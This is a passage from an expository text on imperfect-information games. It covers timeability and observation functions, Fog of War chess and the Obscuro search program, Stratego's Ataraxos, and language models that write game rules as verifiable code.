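Listing the signals in a row avoids splitting the information set but leaves a subtler flaw. If the sneaker is detected, his observed history during the guard's turn is just (sneak). If he is undetected, the signal to attack comes immediately, so he never waits with that observed history. A referee who announced every change in the sneaker's information would therefore make two announcements after he sneaks if he is detected, but only one if he isn't. Kovarik and Lisy call such observations unstable. The flaw matters for search programs because they can't use public states as starting points for smaller games if the players' information doesn't form a tree.

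Adding a dummy move fixes the game without changing anyone's choices or payoffs. After a skilled player sneaks, nature makes a move with only one option, and then he attacks. There is now always exactly one move between sneaking and attacking, so he receives two batches in both cases.

Kovarik and Lisy conclude that modellers shouldn't insist on leaving the original tree untouched. The tree needs no change if, after any given action at an information set, the player either always or never moves again immediately. Otherwise, adding dummy moves fixes it and at most doubles the number of histories. Lengthening the shorter route is enough in the sneaking game because it has no cycle, but dummy moves can't fix the coin game because they only make its cycle longer.

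### Which games fit a model with observations at every step

Kovařík and colleagues prove that every factored-observation stochastic game, a model with separate public and private observations at every step, is timeable and has perfect recall when written out as a tree. Conversely, every timeable game with perfect recall comes from such a model, though dummy moves may have to be added first.

Players in this model can count their observations, so all histories in an information set must have the same number of steps. That number can serve as the clock time.

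For the converse, we start with a timeable game and round its times down to whole numbers. We then insert one dummy move for each time that an action skips. Dave's committee needs two on the direct route, in place of Bob's and Chloe's turns. All histories in an information set now have the same length. We can then treat each history as a state of the world and tell each player the name of her information set when it is her turn. After she moves, she observes her own action and can count the steps until her next turn. She learns nothing new from the count, because it is the same for every history in the information set she reaches next. This padding at most squares the number of histories.

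Such a model can't describe the coin game, because the first player would have one observation fewer than the second when she guesses. Kovařík and colleagues could have allowed untimeable games by letting players receive no observation on some steps, but they doubted that this was desirable. De Jonge's observation function allows steps without observations, so it can describe the coin game.

Battigalli and Generoso describe memory separately from messages, and prove that every information partition of a finite game, even the driver's, results from some combination of the two. In their model, a player who receives no message is "unalert" and processes no information. In the coin game, an unalert player would have to be unaware of how much time has passed.

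### Infinite games

A game without a limit on its length can be untimeable even if it has no cycle. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a player who may keep eating cookies for as long as he rolls sixes. If his opponent can't see how many he has eaten, her next turn must come at a fixed time, but he might eat any number of cookies before it. No fixed time is late enough if each cookie takes at least one unit of time. A fixed time would work if each cookie took half as long as the one before.

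Luckraz (2026), in *Time Structure in Infinite Extensive Games*, drops the minimum gap and extends the cycle test to infinite games, including some played in continuous time. He also relaxes the test by merging two information sets if each can come before the other and giving them the same time, so only longer cycles count as obstacles. The coin game passes this test with both turns at the same moment, although one is supposed to follow the other. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that someone could run the game as written.

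Players in Berwanger and Doyen's infinite games can count the stages, so clocks cause no problem. The obstacle is the fixed alphabet of a finite-state observation machine, as a small example shows.

In one example, every move is a, b or c. A player can't tell apart two histories of the same length if neither contains a c. Once a c occurs, he knows the entire history. A finite machine can describe this partition of histories by reading two of them side by side. It only has to store whether they have differed yet and whether a c has occurred.

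An observation machine would have to send the player one signal per stage from a fixed list. After n moves without a c, there are 2^n possible histories, and if the next move is c, the signal has to identify which one occurred. A list of 1,000 signals is too short after ten moves, since 2^10 = 1,024. Any finite list is eventually too short, so no finite-state observation function can produce this partition.

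Berwanger and Doyen also prove that a partition that a finite machine can describe has a finite-state observation function if and only if there is a fixed limit on how many information sets can directly follow any one information set. If there is such a limit, the machine can number the possible next sets and send the player the number of the one reached. An algorithm can check whether the limit exists.

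Even when a machine that compares two histories can be replaced by one that produces the observations, the replacement may need many more states. Suppose that the moves, each a or b, stay secret for the first k − 1 stages, and the player learns all of them at stage k. The comparing machine needs 2k states, but the one that produces the observations needs 2^k because it has to store every move it will reveal. For k = 10, the first machine needs 20 states and the second needs 1,024.

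### Are untimeable games worth studying?

Jakobsen and colleagues argue that untimeable games "cannot model any real world strategic situation", because nobody can enforce the games' information sets. Kovařík and colleagues also think such games can't occur in real play against people. Neither group rejects game trees in general. Jakobsen and colleagues compare timeability to perfect recall, another restriction that rules out odd cases and may make theorems easier to prove.

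The restriction removes at least one oddity. In 1987, David Kreps and Garey Ramey published a game whose only sequential equilibrium requires a player to respond to strategies that don't fit her own beliefs. Jakobsen and colleagues, following Jörgen Weibull, point out that such examples are possible only because their information sets have no consistent order in time.

Many researchers now assume timeability. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) includes it in the definition of a game, and *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) requires all histories in an information set to have the same length.

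But the mathematics doesn't always need the restriction. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025), which studies how to learn good strategies, notes that its results also hold for games with perfect recall that are not timeable. The claim that untimeable games describe nothing real also assumes that the players have a sense of time, as Jakobsen and colleagues acknowledge. A program that runs only when it has to move and has no access to a clock could play the coin game exactly as written. Poker programs already play under conditions that people can't. To reduce the role of luck in their matches, organisers wipe their memories and have them replay the same hands with the roles reversed.

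Untimeable games can also be good approximations. The bound on how much a player can gain from a clock implies that any Nash equilibrium of a game with perfect recall remains nearly an equilibrium under a schedule that leaks very little information. In the coin game with N = 101, nobody can gain more than 0.01 by using a clock, so the untimed version is a sensible model of a game that people could finish in 101 seconds. This doesn't hold for the 35-player game, because a schedule that leaked little enough information would take longer than the players' lifetimes.

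## Fog of War chess: working back from what is seen to what may have happened

Players learn nothing from timing in Fog of War chess, because they take turns as usual and both get a new view of the board after every move. Working out the actual position is difficult because thousands of positions may fit what a player has seen. Jens Bæk Nielsen and Torben Osted invented the game, also known as dark chess, in 1989. It is now by far the most popular form of chess with hidden information, with about 19,000 active players on chess.com in April 2025.

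### The rules and the observation function

In Fog of War chess, the pieces move as in ordinary chess, but a player sees only the squares that his own pieces occupy or can legally move to. He wins by capturing the enemy king. Nobody warns him when his own king is under attack, and he may leave it there and lose. If an enemy piece blocks one of his pawns, he knows that the pawn can't advance, but he sees the blocking piece only if another of his pieces can capture it. He therefore always knows his legal moves, whereas a player of blindfold chess may not.

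Let s_0 be the starting position, s_k the position after k moves, and V_i(s) everything that player i sees in position s. After a history h of n moves, the observed history is

f_i(h) = (V_i(s_0), V_i(s_1), ..., V_i(s_n))

Each move adds one view to the end, so the prefix requirement holds. The function doesn't need to list a player's own moves separately, because he always sees his own pieces and can work out each of his moves by comparing two successive views.

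### The first two moves

Suppose White opens with a pawn to c4. (Letters stand for columns and numbers for rows, counted from White's side. A square alone means a pawn move, and Q and N stand for queen and knight.) None of White's 20 possible first moves reaches the half of the board that Black can see, so Black sees the same thing after any of them.

Black replies d5. His pawn can now capture White's pawn on c4, so he sees it. Only the first move c4 could have put it there. White then has 23 legal moves, including Qa4.

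| Moves so far | What Black sees besides his own pieces | Histories that fit |
|---|---|---|
| c4 | empty squares in rows 5 and 6 | 20 |
| c4, d5 | also a White pawn on c4, and empty squares on d4, d7, g4 and h3 | 1 |
| c4, d5, Qa4 | the same as before | 16 |

Seven of the 23 moves would have changed Black's view. Capturing on d5 removes his pawn, c5 takes White's pawn out of his sight, d4 blocks his pawn, and e4 puts a second pawn where he could capture it. His bishop would see g4, h3 and Nh3. The other 16 moves look the same to him:

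a3, a4, b3, b4, d3, e3, f3, f4, g3, h4, Na3, Nc3, Nf3, Qc2, Qb3, Qa4

Qa4 attacks Black's king along a diagonal, and Black loses at once if he ignores it. Nc3 attacks Black's d5 pawn a second time. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, a paper on their program Obscuro, Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm point out that no reply deals with both threats. White can therefore gain almost a pawn on average by usually playing Nc3 and occasionally Qa4. In 10,000 games against itself, Obscuro answered White's first move with d5 less than 1% of the time.

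### Finding the histories and weighing them

Any program that plays such a game has to find the full histories that fit its observed history and then judge how likely each one is. To find them, it can take every history that was possible a move ago, extend each one with every legal move, and keep the results that would have produced its current view. In the example, this reduces 23 candidates to 16.

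The probabilities depend on how White plays. If she picks her second move at random, the probability of Qa4 is 1/16. If she plays Nc3 four times out of five and Qa4 otherwise, it is 1/5.

A program can choose a bad strategy even with the right probabilities if it treats them as fixed. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* gives an example. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails, and then player 1 chooses. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if both chose heads, 2 if both chose tails, and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads with probability 2/3. If player 2's probabilities are treated as fixed, heads and tails both earn player 1 an average of 2/3, so every strategy seems equally good. A program playing as player 1 might therefore always choose heads. Player 2 could then choose tails every time, and the program would win nothing.

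A player doesn't need probabilities if one plan works for every history that fits what the player has seen. Stannat (2026), in *Fog of War Chess*, proves that a king and queen can always beat a lone king if White knows where the enemy king starts. White moves her king and queen across the board together, keeping the queen protected, and gradually reduces the area where the enemy king could be. A king and two rooks can also force a win, but a king and one rook can't always do so, although they can in ordinary chess.

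### Why methods from poker do not carry over

Poker programs search from public states. In two-player Texas hold'em, at most 1.6 million combinations of hands are consistent with common knowledge, so a program can list them all.

Fog of War chess has very little public information. Both players know when a move has been made, and both know about every capture, because one makes it and the other sees a piece disappear. But what White can see depends on where her pieces stand, which Black doesn't know. He is therefore unsure both of the position and of what she thinks it might be.

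Zhang and Sandholm compare two positions that could arise after each player has moved twice. In one, White has moved both knights and Black has moved two pawns. In the other, White has moved one knight and a pawn, and Black's queen is already out. A chain of nine steps connects them, and each step links two positions that look the same to one of the players. In the first position, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on for eight levels, that the second is not the true one. This fails at the ninth level, so it is not common knowledge, and a method that starts from common knowledge has to include both positions.

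The numbers can become enormous. Suppose that all the pawns are locked together in the middle and each side has shuffled its other pieces around its first three rows. Each side's two bishops stand on squares of different colours, with 12 squares available to each. The king, queen, two knights and two rooks share the remaining 22 squares, so the number of arrangements is

12 × 12 × (22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / 4 ≈ 2 billion

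Dividing by 4 avoids counting the same position more than once when identical pieces are swapped. A player who sees none of this must consider at least 2 billion positions. The same is true for the opponent, so at least 4 × 10^18 positions are consistent with common knowledge. Such cases are rare because players try to find out where the enemy pieces are. In 1,000 test games, an average of 17,264 positions fitted Obscuro's observations.

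### How Obscuro searches

Obscuro keeps a complete list of the positions that fit what it has seen, usually fewer than a million, and updates it after every move. It stores positions instead of histories because many different move orders lead to the same position. Searching from all of them would take too long, so it starts with those in its search tree from the previous turn and, if there are fewer than 256, adds others from the list at random.

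Obscuro builds a small game around these positions. The game includes the positions that Obscuro considers possible and those that the opponent might consider possible if one of the first group were the true position, but nothing further along the chain. Zhang and Sandholm call this method knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving, or KLUSS. It relies on the assumption that long chains of "I think that you think" hardly ever affect which move is best.

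Rubinstein's e-mail game shows how KLUSS can simplify a game but change its solution. Suppose that player 1's computer has sent two messages. The counts could be (2, 1) or (2, 2), and player 2 might then consider (1, 1) or (3, 2) possible. KLUSS would keep these four cases and drop the rest of the infinite chain. The state is b in all four, so both players could safely choose B in the reduced game. In the full game they never choose B, because the argument against it starts at (0, 0), which KLUSS has dropped. Rubinstein's players want to coordinate and chess players don't, but Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that dropped positions can also matter in contests like chess.

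Obscuro also has to avoid relying on fixed beliefs. In its small game, the opponent first chooses, at each of the opponent's information sets, whether to play on or take the payoff that Obscuro earlier predicted there. This makes Obscuro look for a strategy that doesn't leave the opponent better off than before at any of these information sets. Once it has one, it tries to make its smallest improvement across them as large as possible.

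The search then alternates between two tasks until time runs out. It approximates an equilibrium of the small game by repeatedly shifting probability towards actions that would have done better so far, and it adds further moves to the tree, mainly where the current strategies are likely to lead. Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, evaluates the new positions as if both players could see the whole board. With five seconds per move, the tree contains about a million nodes on average and extends about 11 single moves ahead.

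Finally, Obscuro chooses a move, and it has to randomise because an opponent who could predict its moves would in effect be playing ordinary chess. But it randomises among at most three moves, and plays the most probable one if the opponent could still gain compared with the earlier calculations. Obscuro scored 70%, counting a draw as half a win, against a version of itself without these limits.

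### Results against programs and people

| Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the best earlier program, from 2021 | 834 | 33 | 133 | 85% |
| people with chess.com ratings from 1450 to 2006 | 97 | 0 | 3 | 97% |
| the top-ranked player, rated 2318 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80% |

The second row leaves out 17 games for reasons such as a failed connection or an opponent losing on purpose. The match against the top-ranked player took place over two days, so the player could study the first ten games overnight. Between equal players, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time. Twenty games are enough to show that Obscuro was stronger, but they don't show by how much.

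Some of this strength comes from Stockfish's evaluation of positions. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced it with a crude one that counts only material and visible squares, the full program scored 82% against the weakened version. The weakened version still scored 55% against the previous best program, which also used Stockfish, so the new search contributes too.

Even a perfect player would sometimes lose to a beginner, because good play involves risks. If Obscuro happens to answer c4 with d5 and then Qa4 with d4, it loses its king on the next move.

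KLUSS is not guaranteed to improve a strategy, so the evidence for it comes from these matches. A newer experiment gives some reason for caution. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Sandholm and two colleagues compared several kinds of search on larger games, using neural networks. Extra computing time helped the methods that started from everything consistent with public information, but seemed to hurt the one that started from a single player's information set.

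### Stratego: too many possibilities to list

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces at the start. Both players see every move, but a piece's type stays hidden until it takes part in a battle. Stratego therefore has much more public information than Fog of War chess. However, a program can't keep a complete list of the possible arrangements, because there are over 10^33 of them.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, solve this with a neural network that learns to guess the types of the hidden pieces. Their program, Ataraxos, first plays a huge number of games against itself, recording the true type of each piece. The network learns from these games which types are likely given what a player has seen. During a real game, the network generates possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, and Ataraxos tries candidate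 moves on each. It then adjusts its usual strategy by one small step towards the moves that did well.

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer could look for weaknesses between games, but Ataraxos could not adapt to him. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas an earlier industrial project had spent millions without reaching the level of the best humans. Stratego has far more hidden information than Fog of War chess, which Zhang and Sandholm describe as the turn-based game with the most hidden information in which a program had become superhuman.

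The single step limits both how much a bad estimate can harm Ataraxos's play and how much the search can improve it. Sandholm and his colleagues found that a single step helped only marginally in Battleship, while a program using longer searches won over 80% of games against one without search. Their network generates whole histories, including chance events. It continues to learn as the strategy changes, because the probabilities of the histories depend on the strategy.

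Programs can also reach this level without search during play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for a week on four graphics processors to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Programs that write the observation function

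The developers of these programs supplied the rules of the game. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules as code instead. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a description of the rules and records of five games with random moves, then writes Python functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move, the payoffs and each player's observations. If the code doesn't match the records, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

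For games with hidden information, the model also writes a routine that takes what player i saw and did and returns a full sequence of actions h, including those of nature and the other players. A test plays h through the generated game and checks that player i would have seen and done the same things, meaning that f_i(h) equals the true observed history. A history that passes is possible under the generated rules, but the test doesn't check whether the routine returns likely histories more often than unlikely ones. To choose a move, the program simulates many continuations from such histories and adds up the results for each information set.

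Lehrach and colleagues tested this on ten games, four of them invented so that the model could not have seen them before. The generated programs played against Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which chose its moves directly from the rules and the play so far. The programs won or drew nearly all games of backgammon, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and a new version of chess, and about 90% of games in a new version of tic-tac-toe.

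The other five games have hidden information. For these, Lehrach and colleagues compared two kinds of training records. One kind included the hidden cards and actions, while the other contained only what a single player had seen and done. The table averages the results of moving first and second:

| Game | Hidden information in the records | Only one player's observations |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining (program's points, Gemini's points) | 8.85, 4.02 | 7.05, 6.47 |
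| Leduc poker (average winnings) | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Quadranto, a new game (wins, losses) | 83%, 13% | 70%, 24% |
| Hand of War, a new card game (wins, losses) | 34%, 59% | 48%, 34% |
| Gin rummy (average winnings) | 122 | −17 |

When the records included hidden information, the programs did better than Gemini in every game except Hand of War. But some of these wins are weak evidence of better strategy, because Gemini forfeited almost every game of gin rummy by attempting illegal moves, and the same happened in backgammon and the new version of chess. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also no longer among the strongest models.

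When the records leave out hidden information, nobody can directly check the generated rules for hidden cards. The only remaining test is to rebuild a history from the observations and check that it produces the same observations. Code could pass this test while representing the hidden part of the game incorrectly, although the written rules make this harder. In Bargaining, the routine rebuilt a fitting history in every test case when the records included hidden information, but in only 67% of cases when they did not. In gin rummy, the rate fell from 54% to 10%. When the program moved second in gin rummy, it lost on average and forfeited 76% of games through its own errors. Results improved in Hand of War, perhaps because the model could represent the hidden part of the game more simply.

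Smaller models can learn to write such code too. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a model with three billion parameters on 30 games. The model improved, but games with hidden information remained difficult.

Code can pass the tests and still be wrong. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had a language model write code for a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden information, but withheld the rule about what the players can't see. The code predicted the effect of every move correctly but gave players the right observation only 2% of the time. A test that checks only how positions change can't detect this error. Lehrach and colleagues also test the observations when the records contain the hidden information, so they would probably have caught it.

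Choosing which games to test on is a harder problem. Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon with a deliberately wrong routine for working out the hidden state. The routine passed all 8,156 checks on random games, but a program using it lost every game against a competent opponent, because competent players always reached the situations where the routine was wrong and random players almost never did. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a competently played one exposed the error. Five random games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, can miss much more common events. If a rule matters in 2.5% of random games, the probability that it matters in none of the five is 0.975^5, or 88%.
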